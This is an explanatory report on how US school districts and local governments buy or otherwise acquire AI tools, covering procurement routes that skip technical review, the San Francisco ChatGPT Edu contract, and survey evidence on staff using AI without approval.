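# Procurement and AI governance in schools and local government

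## How do schools and local governments buy software, and why does AI governance depend on it?

Public procurement is how a public body obtains goods and services from outside suppliers. School districts, cities, counties and towns in the United States obtain artificial intelligence through much the same process they use for school buses, office paper and software. AI governance means the rules and decisions that determine which AI systems an organisation uses and on what terms. For a body that does not build its own systems, AI governance begins with a purchase or a substitute for one, such as a free account or a gift. The vendor is the company that supplies the product, whether or not it built the AI model inside.

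Very few local bodies build their own AI. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the cities had no capacity to develop it. The sample leaned towards large cities, so the typical town is probably even less able to do so. A town that can't build AI can still choose, refuse or bargain over what it buys, but mostly before it signs a contract.

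### The buyers and the people who decide

American local government is divided into many small units. Pennsylvania alone has 2,555 municipalities, and nearly 90 percent of them have fewer than 10,000 residents. In these boroughs and townships, a handful of employees handle everything from procurement to payroll, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*.

Small school districts also have few IT staff. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), the professional association of school technology leaders, found that 78% of districts with fewer than 1,750 students had one to three IT staff, while 64% of districts with 25,000 to 149,999 students had 50 or more. Across all sizes, 65% of technology leaders reported too few staff for cybersecurity. In many places, one or two people would have to carry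 out any checks that a state or university recommends to buyers, while also fixing the network and handing out laptops.

In school districts and local governments large enough to divide the work, several people have a say. The department that wants the product (the police, the permit office, the curriculum director) starts the purchase and usually pays for it. A procurement office runs the competition and keeps it within purchasing law. A lawyer drafts or checks the contract. IT staff check the product's security and whether it works with existing systems. The elected city council or school board may vote at the end. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) note in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that some cities, but not all, put every contract before a public council meeting.

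IT staff's power to block purchases depends on local custom. In one of the seven cities, every employee had to open a ticket and start an IT review before buying new software. In another, departments such as the police and the public schools could buy technology without consulting IT. In a technical review, qualified staff examine a product's security, its data handling and, for AI, its accuracy and behaviour. The review is called a review gate when a product must pass it before anyone may buy or use the product. Without a gate, departments are free to ignore the reviewer's advice.

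In CoSN's survey of school technology leaders, 52% of respondents sit in the superintendent's cabinet, the district's senior leadership team, and only 5% said that the leadership does not consult them. Yet when CoSN asked how districts check that a new product will work with their other systems, 24% had no established process and handled it case by case.

### An ordinary purchase, step by step

Suppose a city wants a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions about permits and rubbish collection. The practices below come from interviews by Johnson and colleagues. Their interviewees tended to follow six steps when they bought through open competition.

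1. The permit office states a need. Its phone lines are overloaded, and it describes what a tool would have to do. This is also where the office settles on a chatbot over, say, two more clerks, often after a sales demonstration. Vendors' representatives did much of the educating about AI in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied.

2. The procurement office publishes a solicitation, a formal invitation to suppliers to compete. It usually takes the form of a request for proposals (RFP), in which the city lists its requirements and puts questions to vendors. If the city wants to know how often the chatbot gives wrong answers, this is the place to ask, since vendors tended not to report such things unprompted. In one real chatbot purchase, the city's team never discussed false answers with the vendor.

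3. City employees score the proposals. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the team. They then met to pick three finalists for live demonstrations. A vendor with a more accurate chatbot gains nothing from this if accuracy is not on the scorecard.

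4. The city and the winner negotiate a contract, generally from templates that lawyers wrote earlier. It fixes the price, the term, minimum security standards, ownership of the data and who pays if somebody sues the city over bias. Details matter more than they seem to at the time: one city, struggling to reach its vendor, found that its contract allowed five support calls. Alongside the main terms there may be a data processing agreement (DPA), the contract that sets out what a vendor may do with the data it receives. US schools often call it a data privacy agreement. For the chatbot, it would settle whether the vendor may train its models on the questions residents type in.

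5. Someone with authority approves the contract. Where that is the council, voting in public, residents have a chance to object before the city commits itself.

6. The city puts the chatbot to use and manages the contract: it trains staff, pays invoices, watches performance, and eventually renews or leaves.

The order of these steps makes buying AI especially difficult. Vendors kept their systems behind a paywall, so cities had to sign a contract before they could use the product with their own residents and data. Problems tended to appear in the sixth step, after the city had fixed its terms in the fourth. Several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted contracts for this reason. A pilot would help if the vendor agreed to one.

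Buyers of ordinary software check whether it is secure, easy to use and compatible with what they have, and they assume it does what its programmers intended. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll package. But a chatbot or a gunshot detector can run exactly as built and still be wrong much of the time, and buyers who reused their standard software questions did not typically ask about such errors.

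### Shorter ways to buy

Not every purchase goes through all six steps, nor should it. A purchasing pathway is the route by which a public body acquires a product, and two of the shorter pathways come up often with AI.

A cost threshold is the price below which staff may buy without competition or central approval, often with a government purchasing card. The amount varies by city. One procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that thresholds are a way to "triage risk", using dollar value to identify the riskiest projects. Price is a decent proxy for risk when a city buys furniture, but a poor one for a free transcription tool that sends recordings of city meetings to an outside company.

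A piggyback contract is a purchase made by adopting the terms that another public body has already agreed with the vendor. Some of these purchases are planned in advance through cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can join. For a borough with five employees this is probably the sensible choice, since a state's lawyers will usually get better terms than the borough could. But the borough also inherits any gaps in the state's contract. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026), analysed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3% of provisions, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and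 fairness and accountability for 2.4%. These shares don't measure how many contracts lack protection, since one strong clause in a long contract may be all a buyer needs. But AI-specific terms do seem to be rare, even in the contracts of governments with far more lawyers than a borough has.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities most often acquire AI without a full solicitation, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to govern AI through RFPs.

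### What schools and cities are buying

The best recent figures for schools come from the CoSN survey. CoSN emailed 45 questions to district technology leaders in mid-January 2026 and closed the survey at the start of March. It counted one response per district from 607 districts in 44 states, 93% of them public school districts. CoSN's 4% margin of error covers only chance variation, so it does not account for the possibility that districts interested in technology were more likely to respond. Lightspeed Systems, one of the survey's partners, sells student monitoring software.

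Much of the AI that districts run has little to do with lessons. In CoSN's 2026 survey, 41% of respondents reported AI in cameras, 38% in student safety monitoring (software that looks for signs of danger in what students do online), 18% in intrusion detection, 14% in licence plate recognition and 9% in facial recognition. Only 36% reported no AI in operations, down from 63% a year earlier. Part of that fall is due to CoSN adding options to the question in 2026, including student safety monitoring. But reported AI use in cameras, an option in both years, rose from 26% to 41%, while facial recognition rose only from 8% to 9%.

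For teaching and office work, districts tend to choose AI built into larger products. More than half had initiatives with productivity suites such as Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot (54% for administrative staff, 53% for teachers), and 41% were introducing AI platforms for instruction. The share of districts with initiatives for stand-alone generative AI for teachers fell from 30% to 23%, the only kind of initiative to decline.

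Cities buy a wider mix of tools. The employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed mentioned translation services and chatbots for residents, licence plate readers and gunshot detection for the police, sensors and snow plough routing, tools to help allocate funding or plan school bus routes, and general office assistants.

All of these counts are probably too low, because they depend on what one official knows. In one of the seven cities, an employee said the city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had.

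### Guidelines have spread faster than buying rules

In CoSN's survey, 79% of districts had some kind of AI guidelines in 2026, up from 57% in 2025. Most of this work concerns conduct. The survey found that 56% had covered generative AI in their acceptable use policy, which tells students and staff what they may do on school systems, and 46% had addressed academic integrity. Only 19% had changed their policy on adopting instructional materials and technology. That was up from 12%, the smallest rise among the policies CoSN asked about.

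A district may already have a sound approval process that doesn't mention AI, and most respondents said that they vet free tools in some way, so this does not mean that four districts in five let anything in. The mismatch still matters, because an acceptable use policy can forbid students to hand in a chatbot's essay, but it doesn't govern whether the district buys cameras with facial recognition or what the camera company may do with the footage. Those decisions fall to whoever handles the purchase.

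### Where the claim about purchasing came from

Several legal scholars have argued that public bodies in practice govern technology through purchasing, whether they mean to or not. The argument started with police surveillance. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) traced how three police and justice agencies in California and Washington got new equipment. Seattle's council approved police drones without realising it. One member later said, "We didn't even know we owned drones," then learned that the council had voted for them two years before. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a centre that would link the city's surveillance systems. In San Diego, elected officials were only dimly aware that the agency they supervised had deployed facial recognition.

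Crump attributed this to federal money. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government gave local police large grants for equipment (one programme alone awarded $9.9 billion between 2003 and 2014) without ensuring that elected officials helped choose the equipment or that anyone wrote rules for its use. Three prominent controversies cannot show how common this was, but they show that officials can hold a formal vote without anybody deciding the policy question.

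Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, applied this point to machine learning. Whoever designs a predictive system has to decide what it predicts, which data it learns from, and how many false alarms to accept for each correct warning. These are policy choices, and an agency that buys the finished product accepts the vendor's decisions, often without knowing they were made. Their leading example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk of reoffending. Even when a challenge reached the state's supreme court, the judges could not establish how the software used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger argued that purchasing law does little to help, because it exists to secure good prices and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. They wanted agencies to drop the "procurement mindset" and treat such purchases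 as policymaking, with expert reasoning and public participation.

Ben Dor and Coglianese argue in *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021) that because a vendor's obligations come from its contract, a government can write transparency into that contract. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022), describes a Texas school district that relied partly on a private firm's secret algorithm to decide which teachers to dismiss. The firm refused to disclose its method, the teachers sued, and a federal court allowed their due process claim to go to trial. A contract that waived some trade secrecy in advance would have let the district explain its decisions. Ben Dor and Coglianese also predicted that large vendors would extend such standards to their private customers, as had happened with data encryption.

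The claim that AI governance depends on procurement combines a description, that the important choices get made at purchase, with a hope, that buyers can use the purchase to obtain better AI. Crump, and Mulligan and Bamberger, give real evidence for the first. The second requires buyers who know what to ask and vendors who will agree, and a borough of 5,000 people can't safely assume either.

Some critics would rather govern AI by law. Johnson and colleagues raise direct regulation of AI vendors as an alternative. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells (2024) judges the United Kingdom's "regulation by contract" a failure and proposes an independent authority over public bodies' use of AI. Other critics emphasize rules about use, such as the written policies that Crump wanted for every surveillance technology. These rules bind the police or the school however they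 acquired the product.

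## By which routes does AI arrive without a technical review?

Most AI in American city government seems to have arrived by routes other than open bidding. The main evidence is an interview study by Johnson and colleagues. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they spoke to 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each and asked them to walk through an AI purchase in their city. They also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where available, mainly to check what the employees had told them.

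The sample leans towards big cities largely because of how the researchers recruited interviewees. They began with their own professional contacts and asked them for further introductions, a method called snowball sampling. Seven of the eight cities they invited took part. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for cities of more than 500,000 residents, and only three worked for cities that the study classed as small (up to 200,000). Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation offices.

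The researchers did not count AI purchases. They inferred that most skip a formal solicitation from what 19 people knew about their own cities. The finding is probably right, because interviewees are more likely to have missed informal purchases than formal ones. One IT leader said it was hard even to find out about cheap tools until after departments had bought them. Small towns could differ in either direction, since a town hall with five employees may have no review to avoid, but a new tool there is also hard to hide.

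### Seven routes and what each one skips

An ordinary purchase has six steps: stating a need, publishing a solicitation, scoring proposals, negotiating a contract, approving it, and using the product. The table lists seven other routes, the steps each usually skips, and the people who may never hear of the purchase. The table describes a city with no separate review gate, and details vary from place to place.

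| Route | Steps it usually skips | Who may never hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase under a cost threshold | Solicitation, scoring, negotiation, approval | Procurement office, IT staff, lawyers, council |
| Free account | Everything before use | Everyone except the employee who signed up |
| Donation | Solicitation, scoring, often council approval | Council and public |
| University partnership | Solicitation, scoring, often council approval | Procurement office, council |
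| Piggyback contract | Solicitation, scoring, usually negotiation | Staff who would have questioned the vendor |
| Added feature | Everything before use | Possibly everyone, until it appears on screen |
| Department that buys without asking IT | Possibly none | IT staff |

A card purchase takes a few minutes. An employee finds a subscription, pays with a government card, accepts the vendor's standard terms online and starts work. Nobody compares the tool with its rivals, and no lawyer reads the terms. In one large city that Johnson and colleagues studied, IT staff had little control over purchases below a limit somewhere in the tens of thousands of dollars, and little sight of them. (The researchers masked the exact figure.)

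A free account leaves even less of a trace because there is no card statement to check. The City of San Francisco strongly discourages its staff from using consumer AI tools for city business and requires "prior departmental approval" for anyone who wants to. This means a second person knows about the tool, but it is not a technical review, and the manager who gives approval may know no more about the tool than the employee does. As an alternative, the city has made Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat available to nearly 30,000 employees.

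Some free products come with an agreement between the vendor and the employer. OpenAI offers a free version of its chatbot, ChatGPT for Teachers, to verified staff of American schools. *OpenAI expands free ChatGPT for Teachers to 55 school systems* (Hall, 2026) reported that the company added those systems to the programme in August 2026. *Virginia Beach Schools enters partnership with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT to educators* (White, 2026) and *Baltimore schools team up with OpenAI for teachers to use ChatGPT* (CBS News) each covered one such district. OpenAI counted 103 school organisations in 30 states, which together employ more than 300,000 people, not all of whom necessarily use the chatbot.

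The leaders of these districts openly agreed to use the product, and OpenAI announced a data privacy agreement covering 16 states. Because the product is free, though, districts lose the usual reasons to publish a solicitation, score competing products or take a budget request to the board. They can still run a technical review, but no deadline or invoice prompts them to. OpenAI has promised free access through June 2028. If it charges after that, districts will make their first purchasing decision about a tool their teachers have already used for two or three years.

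### Gifts and university partnerships

In 2018 New Orleans residents learned that their police had been using software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to decide where to send officers. Johnson and colleagues explain that because Palantir donated the software, the agreement did not trigger the city's usual checks, including debate and approval by the council. Key officials and council members did not know the partnership existed.

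The New Orleans rules did not treat gifts as purchases. That is harmless for a box of library books, but this gift was software that influences where the police go, and its effect on policing mattered more than its price.

Schools face a similar problem when parents raise money for classroom tools. The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) tells staff that its legal, curriculum and technology departments must still review apps bought with a parent-teacher association's funds. In May 2025, its published rules also prohibited any app that had not been through the approval process and required a signed memorandum for free apps. On paper, these rules closed several of the routes in the table.

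A school board may be asked to review a free product only after the agreement has taken effect. On 25 June 2025, OUSD, the school district in neighbouring Oakland, asked its board to ratify a no-cost agreement with SchoolOpsAI (agenda item L-134). The company would combine data from the district's learning and information systems and advise the leaders of Skyline High School on how to support students. The term had begun on 1 April, so if the company started on time, it had been working with the school for nearly three months before the board saw the item. OUSD put the agreement to the board again on 13 August, this time for approval. Oakland's process was better than New Orleans's because the agreement appeared in public with a data sharing agreement attached. But refusing it would have meant stopping a project that was, at least formally, under way.

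University partnerships work much like gifts. A research group offers a tool, often free, and a department agrees to try it. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments from the same research team, notes that American cities have obtained predictive policing software through academic collaborations and donations, without the usual oversight. Academic partners can also bring scrutiny that a city could not afford. Some employees in the interview study had started working with researchers to evaluate a generative AI pilot. Much depends on whether the university is evaluating a tool for the city or trying out its own.

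### Borrowed contracts and independent departments

Lawyers have usually worked on a piggyback contract, but for the first buyer. The second buyer often adopts the terms without renegotiating them, so a contract written before generative AI probably won't cover it. Any technical review was also done for the first buyer's circumstances. Eslami and colleagues give the example of camera software that detects potholes, which might work on newly paved streets and fail on others. A good result in one city would therefore be weak evidence for a city with older roads.

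A department that can buy without asking IT, as the police could in one of the seven cities, may still follow every purchasing rule. It could publish a solicitation, score ten proposals and take the winner to council, yet the product would reach staff without anyone from the city's IT office having looked at it. This route is hard to spot from a council agenda because the paperwork looks complete.

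### Features that arrive in an update

A vendor can add an AI feature to a product already under contract. Suppose a school district approved a video-call service in 2021, after staff checked where the vendor stored recordings and a lawyer read the contract. Three years later, the vendor adds an assistant that transcribes and summarizes each call. The price stays the same and nobody signs anything, so nothing prompts a second review. The words of every call may now go to a language model that no one at the district has examined.

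Johnson and colleagues heard that one city had stopped paying for Zoom, a video-call service, because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Few buyers can as easily give up software that runs the whole office. Six of the 19 interviewees described trouble disabling AI features in software their city needed, and some vendors refused to let cities opt out at all.

A school district can withhold general-purpose chatbots and still have plenty of AI that students use directly. Prince George's County Public Schools (PGCPS), in Maryland, offered students no such chatbot when it published its list of approved tools. Yet PGCPS's *AI Tools* names seven products with generative AI features for students, several of them limited to certain courses or grades, and adds that certain textbooks include AI features too. Not every buyer could produce such a list, but it doesn't record which products had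 AI when the district first bought them.

Students in San Francisco already had Google's chatbot and AI search summaries on their school-issued laptops when the district blocked them in December 2026, according to Focal News' *SFUSD Blocks Google AI Search Features on Student Chromebooks* (2026). The district acted after more than 1,200 parents had signed a petition. Its rules require staff to evaluate new tools or features that the original contract did not list. Such a rule works only if somebody notices the new feature, and a vendor can change a search page for every school in the country within hours.

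Eslami and colleagues describe another route, in which the buyer acquires no AI product. A vendor may use AI to do the work it was hired for, as when a consultant drafts a city's traffic study with a chatbot. Unless the contract requires disclosure, the city may never learn that the consultant used AI.

### Why purchasing rules sort by price

Cost thresholds have a sensible origin. A competition takes weeks of staff time, which makes no sense for a $300 chair when the public can lose only about $300 on it. Auditors can also use price to see where fraud would be profitable.

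A single subscription to an AI tool falls far below the small-purchase limits. *Small Purchases, Big Risks*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes a small-purchase range of $100 to $4,999 for IT in California, Pennsylvania and New York state government, and typical AI subscriptions of $20 or $30 a month. A manager could cover 20 people for a year for $4,800 at the lower price, or 13 people for $4,680 at the higher one. Either team could put case files or draft decisions into the tool all year without exceeding the limit.

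Local spending limits vary in amount and purpose. In the large city that Johnson and colleagues described, a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars (the exact figure is masked) determined whether anyone outside the department needed to know about a purchase. In the San Francisco school district, a purchase costing more than $109,000 may require a school board vote, according to rules the district published in May 2025. Neither limit depends on what a product does or whose data it receives.

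The price of ChatGPT is only loosely related to how many people can use it. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the University of California was buying ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for educational institutions, for all its students and faculty as part of a $1.2 million agreement. California State University, a separate public system, paid $15 million to cover 500,000 users from July 2025 to June 2026, or $2.50 per user per month. For the first half of 2025 it had paid about $1.9 million for 40,000 users, or roughly $8 per user per month, as LAist established from public records. San Bernardino's school district agreed to $19 per user per month in November 2024, while employers pay nothing for teachers' access through the free programme.

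Part of that price difference is a volume discount, and the versions may differ in features. But a user who pastes a student's medical history into ChatGPT does the same thing whether the price is $19 or $2.50. The danger depends on the data, the task and the number of people affected, and a vendor that wants market share can lower the price without changing any of them.

### ChatGPT Edu in San Francisco's schools

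On 22 January 2026 the San Francisco school district's technology services officer signed an order for ChatGPT Edu covering up to 12,000 users. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI countersigned four days later and that the term ran from 2 February 2026 to 1 February 2027. The school board was not due to vote on the contract until 10 February, and staff had placed it on the consent calendar, the list of items a board approves together without discussion.

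Board members received a version with the price and a line about the terms blacked out. Members raised concerns, and by the next morning the item was off the agenda. The district then said the deal involved no financial cost. It did not explain why, and Mission Local could not establish whether a private donor was paying.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local non-profit newsroom, San Francisco adopted the student privacy terms that OpenAI had given San Bernardino's district, which among other things bar the company from training its models on student data. The free offer therefore also involved a kind of piggybacking on another district's terms. The order did not specify whether students could use the accounts.

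At San Bernardino's price of $19 per user per month, San Francisco's 12,000 users would have cost $2,736,000 a year, about 25 times the $109,000 above which a contract may need the board's approval. San Francisco might have bargained for less, but even at Cal State's $2.50 the order would have come to $360,000 a year, more than three times the limit. At no cost, it falls below any limit. A rule that looked only at price would have sent the accounts to an elected board if San Francisco had paid for them, but would have required no review of the same accounts when they were free.

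The district sent the free contract to its board, which a price rule alone would not have required, but only after signing it. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this sort of approval "rubber-stamping" in an interview with the Public Press. One of the district's technology officers signed the order, so the technology staff were not bypassed, but there was no public decision beforehand. Neither Mission Local nor the Public Press mentions any test of how well ChatGPT does the work staff would give it. The district's rules for new apps require at least three months for review, but they concentrate on curriculum fit, data protection and compatibility.

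The district had little else in place to fill the gap. Two days before the signature it had updated its web page on AI, and SFUSD states there that its staff guidelines are not board-approved policy. In September 2026 it still had no AI policy, and schools were setting their own rules, according to Haney and Barton (2026), in *SFUSD has no AI policy. What does that mean for students?*

Maxwell (2026), in *SFUSD's Maria Su Talks AI In Schools*, wrote that month that the district had recently signed with OpenAI for 12,000 teachers and staff, but the article links to the Public Press story from February, so it is not evidence of a new agreement or a later vote. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the board ever voted on the contract or how many accounts went live. The board plans to vote on an AI policy in March 2027, a month after the contract's original term expires.

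### The case for quick routes

Few procurement professionals would say that every AI tool should go through a full solicitation, and they have good reasons.

One reason staff bypass technical review is that it is slow. San Francisco's schools ask for requests by 1 October for the spring semester and by 1 April for the following school year. A teacher who discovers a useful app in November would have to wait until the next autumn, and by then the vendor may well have changed the model it runs on. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that competitive solicitations were inefficient and cumbersome. If the official route takes most of a year and opening a free account takes a minute, some staff will open the account.

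Small purchases also let a buyer get past a vendor's paywall and test whether a product works. A month's subscription for a few volunteers, with no sensitive data, costs very little. One of the seven cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5. If the tool had been useless, the city would have found out before signing a larger contract.

A borough whose clerk also runs payroll cannot hold a competitive procurement for a grammar checker, and the effort would not be worthwhile. In *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (2023), Autio, Cummings and colleagues recommended that governments sort AI uses by type, so that buyers could move quickly on simple tools and spend their time on those that might affect fairness or liberty. The paper drew mostly on interviews with federal officials in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Google Cloud funded the work, and vendors do gain from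 faster buying, but the recommendation is reasonable on its merits.

All of this supports quick purchases, but it gives much less support to purchases without a qualified review, because a review need not be slow or tied to a competition. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews outside the formal buying process, so they could also cover free and cheap tools. One reviewer described telling colleagues with a low-risk request that "you'll be on your way tomorrow". Another city keeps a list of approved tools that staff can adopt without asking again. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that share AI policies and templates, suggests sorting systems by how severe the harm could be and whether the people affected can opt out. Both are better guides than price, and a clerk can roughly judge them in a few minutes.

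Even when reviews are fast, reviewers need to know that a tool exists. One city added a box to its purchasing software for staff to tick if a purchase involved AI, and the software sent those requests to trained reviewers. This works for card purchases and piggyback contracts if the city runs them all through the same system, which few of the seven cities did. Free accounts and features added to existing products never pass through purchasing software. A buyer will learn of an added feature in time only if the vendor gives notice before switching it on, and Eslami and colleagues advise cities to write that duty into the contract.

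## How much AI is used without anyone's approval?

Shadow AI is the usual name for AI that people use for work or school without their organisation's knowledge or approval. Purchasing records can't show how common it is, because free accounts leave no invoice. Researchers and reporters have instead surveyed staff, counted the tools that people open on school systems, and obtained chat histories under public records laws. Some governments also take inventories of their own AI use.

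Surveys suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of office staff in US local government use AI without approval. There is much less evidence on schools.

### What staff admit in surveys

The most direct figures come from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants. In its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 34% of professionals admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026), an article for the company's research institute, reports a share of about 27% among government professionals.

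Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) describes the sample behind these numbers as 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, who responded from 62 countries in March and April 2026. The government professionals among them are therefore people such as government lawyers and tax officials rather than typical town hall staff, and they are not necessarily American or in local government. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the 27% could be off by about six percentage points in either direction through chance alone.

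Thomson Reuters has a commercial reason to favor a high figure, since its report argues that professionals turn to unsanctioned tools when their employers don't provide good ones. But people tend to under-report breaking rules, even in surveys, which would make the figure too low. It's hard to say which bias is larger.

Many employees don't know what their employer allows, so they can only guess whether their own AI use is approved. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, surveyed more than 1,000 civil servants in twelve states and found that 51% didn't know whether their organisation had any policy on generative AI. UNC School of Government's *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 59% of employees had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

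The answer also depends on the rules in force. Chapel Hill, North Carolina, requires staff to get approval from its technology department before they create an account with any generative AI service, including a free one. A clerk who opens a private ChatGPT account there without approval breaks that rule, but she would break no rule in a borough with no policy, where her manager may know and not mind. If the borough adopted Chapel Hill's rule, its measured shadow AI use would rise immediately, even if staff behaved as before.

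Many small municipalities are in the borough's position. Pitt Cyber, a policy institute at the University of Pittsburgh, and a local non-profit surveyed officials in small Pennsylvania municipalities, and Pitt Cyber's leaders described the results in Tech Policy Press in July 2026. The 35 respondents were mostly senior staff from townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly. More than a quarter used personal, free accounts for work tasks, and most had no generative AI policy. Around two-fifths described their leadership's position as neutral or unclear, and only two said their leaders actively discouraged AI.

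More than a quarter of Pitt Cyber's 35 respondents is nine or ten people. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share from about 14% to 42%. The respondents were self-selected, and officials with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply. But they run small governments and are officials whom larger surveys rarely reach, and their answer is close to the Thomson Reuters figure.

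### Surveys that count use but not approval

Several larger surveys cover the relevant workforce but don't measure whether AI use was approved. In the best of these, MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed about 2,000 state and local government employees. ICMA, the professional association of city and county managers, published the results as sponsored content. Of the respondents, 46% used AI tools at work and 17% used them daily. In ICMA's *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, the researcher Gerald Young said that about a third reported that their employer required them to use AI, while more than half said it was their team's preference. Managers may have approved those teams' use, so the second figure doesn't measure unapproved use.

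The MissionSquare survey allows a rough estimate of unapproved AI use. About 35% reported using commercial AI software available online. This is almost certainly a share of those who use AI, because the other kinds of tool would otherwise add up to more users than the survey found. Since 46% of staff reported using AI, about 16% of all staff use this software. Some of them will have had approval, so 16% would be an overestimate of unapproved use if everyone had answered frankly.

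A second calculation gives a much higher number. The UNC School of Government cites a recent survey of American public sector workers in which 72% used AI at work. Only 32% of those users had access to enterprise-grade tools, which are versions that an employer buys with its own security and privacy terms. That means 49% of all workers surveyed used AI without such a tool from their employer. Some of them will be using a free product that their manager has approved, so 49% is probably an upper limit on unapproved use.

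| Survey | Who answered | Use AI at work | Closest figure to unapproved use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | 1,816 professionals in 62 countries | 74% several times a week | 27% in government, 34% overall |
| Pitt Cyber, in Tech Policy Press, 2026 | 35 officials in small Pennsylvania municipalities | Two-thirds at least monthly | More than a quarter, on personal free accounts |
| MissionSquare, in ICMA | About 2,000 US state and local employees | 46% | About 16%, on commercial tools (calculated) |
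| US public sector survey, cited by UNC School of Government | US public sector workers | 72% | 49%, without enterprise tools (calculated) |
| KPMG and Melbourne, cited by UNC School of Government, 2025 | Employees in general | 58% regularly | 41%, on free public tools (calculated) |
| Hoover Institution, undated | Over 1,000 US civil servants in twelve states | 25% | Not asked |

The Hoover survey is probably the oldest in the table, since it compares public and private sector workers in early 2024, and its age may explain much of its low figure. Its most useful finding is how much use varied between jobs. Among university staff, 71% used generative AI, but the share was between zero and 13% among social workers, prison officers, police and several other groups. Those last groups handle some of the most sensitive records in government, and may also have the most reason to deny using a chatbot.

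Surveys of attitudes don't help much in estimating unapproved AI use. KNKX, a public radio station in Washington State, reported that nearly 80% of respondents to a state and local government survey by the consulting firm EY were concerned about a lack of clear regulations on AI use, but this doesn't show how many staff have opened AI accounts without approval.

### What school login data counts

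Companies that run classroom software can record which other tools people open, so schools have usage data that city halls mostly lack. The best-known figure comes from Instructure, which makes Canvas, a platform where teachers post lessons and collect assignments. Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (August 2026) reported that, by Instructure's count, districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools. Instructure based this on records of tools launched through Canvas by more than 12.6 million school users.

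The figure of three thousand tools gives almost no information about shadow AI. It covers digital tools of every kind, not just AI, and does not separate products that passed a review from those that teachers added on their own. It also counts every tool that was available to people in the district, and Instructure found that students and educators used only four of them on average.

The number of digital tools per district was also high before AI could have had much effect on it. THE Journal's *K–12 Institutions Struggling to Manage More Digital Tools* (2023) reported an average of 2,591 for the 2022–23 school year, and ChatGPT came out partway through that year. The average was 2,739 in the edition described in The Learning Counsel's *New LearnPlatform by Instructure Report Finds Increases in More Unique Digital Tools*, and 2,982 for 2024–25, according to eSchool News (2025).

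The 2026 figure is not comparable with the earlier ones because the method changed. The earlier editions counted tools that people accessed, which Instructure's LearnPlatform service tracked through browsers and school-managed devices. The 2024–25 edition, *The EdTech Top 40*, covered 3.7 million students and 546,000 educators. The 2026 figure comes from Canvas launches and a different population, so the small rise from 2,982 to 3,001 is not evidence of a trend.

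The older method does explain how a district reaches such a total. ClassLink's *Despite Push to Pare Back Ed Tech* puts the average at about 50 tools per educator in 2024–25. If each of a district's 1,000 teachers opens a few tools that nobody else does, the district's list runs into the thousands, and most entries have only a handful of users. ChatGPT was among the 40 most used products by then, so a general chatbot was in common use on school systems, but the ranking doesn't show how many of those districts had approved it.

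Login data also misses students who use chatbots on their own phones and teachers who use them to write reports at home on personal laptops. And when a vendor adds an AI feature to a product the district already has, the number of tools stays the same. So although the 3,001 figure greatly overstates how much software people use, it probably understates how much AI they encounter.

The school surveys at hand measure AI use in general, whether or not it was approved. THE Journal's *Teacher Workload and Staff Vacancies Remain Top Challenges for Schools* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 educators and administrators by PowerSchool, a school software company, in which 57% reported using AI to draft communications. Many of them presumably used a product their district provides.

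### The chat logs from Everett and Bellingham

The best source on what people type into AI tools, which surveys can't show, is a set of chat histories from two cities in Washington State. Nate Sanford, a reporter for the broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, filed public records requests with nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of conversations from nearly every department in both cities. Cascade PBS's programme *The Newsfeed* later said that his reporting had led to similar investigations elsewhere in the country.

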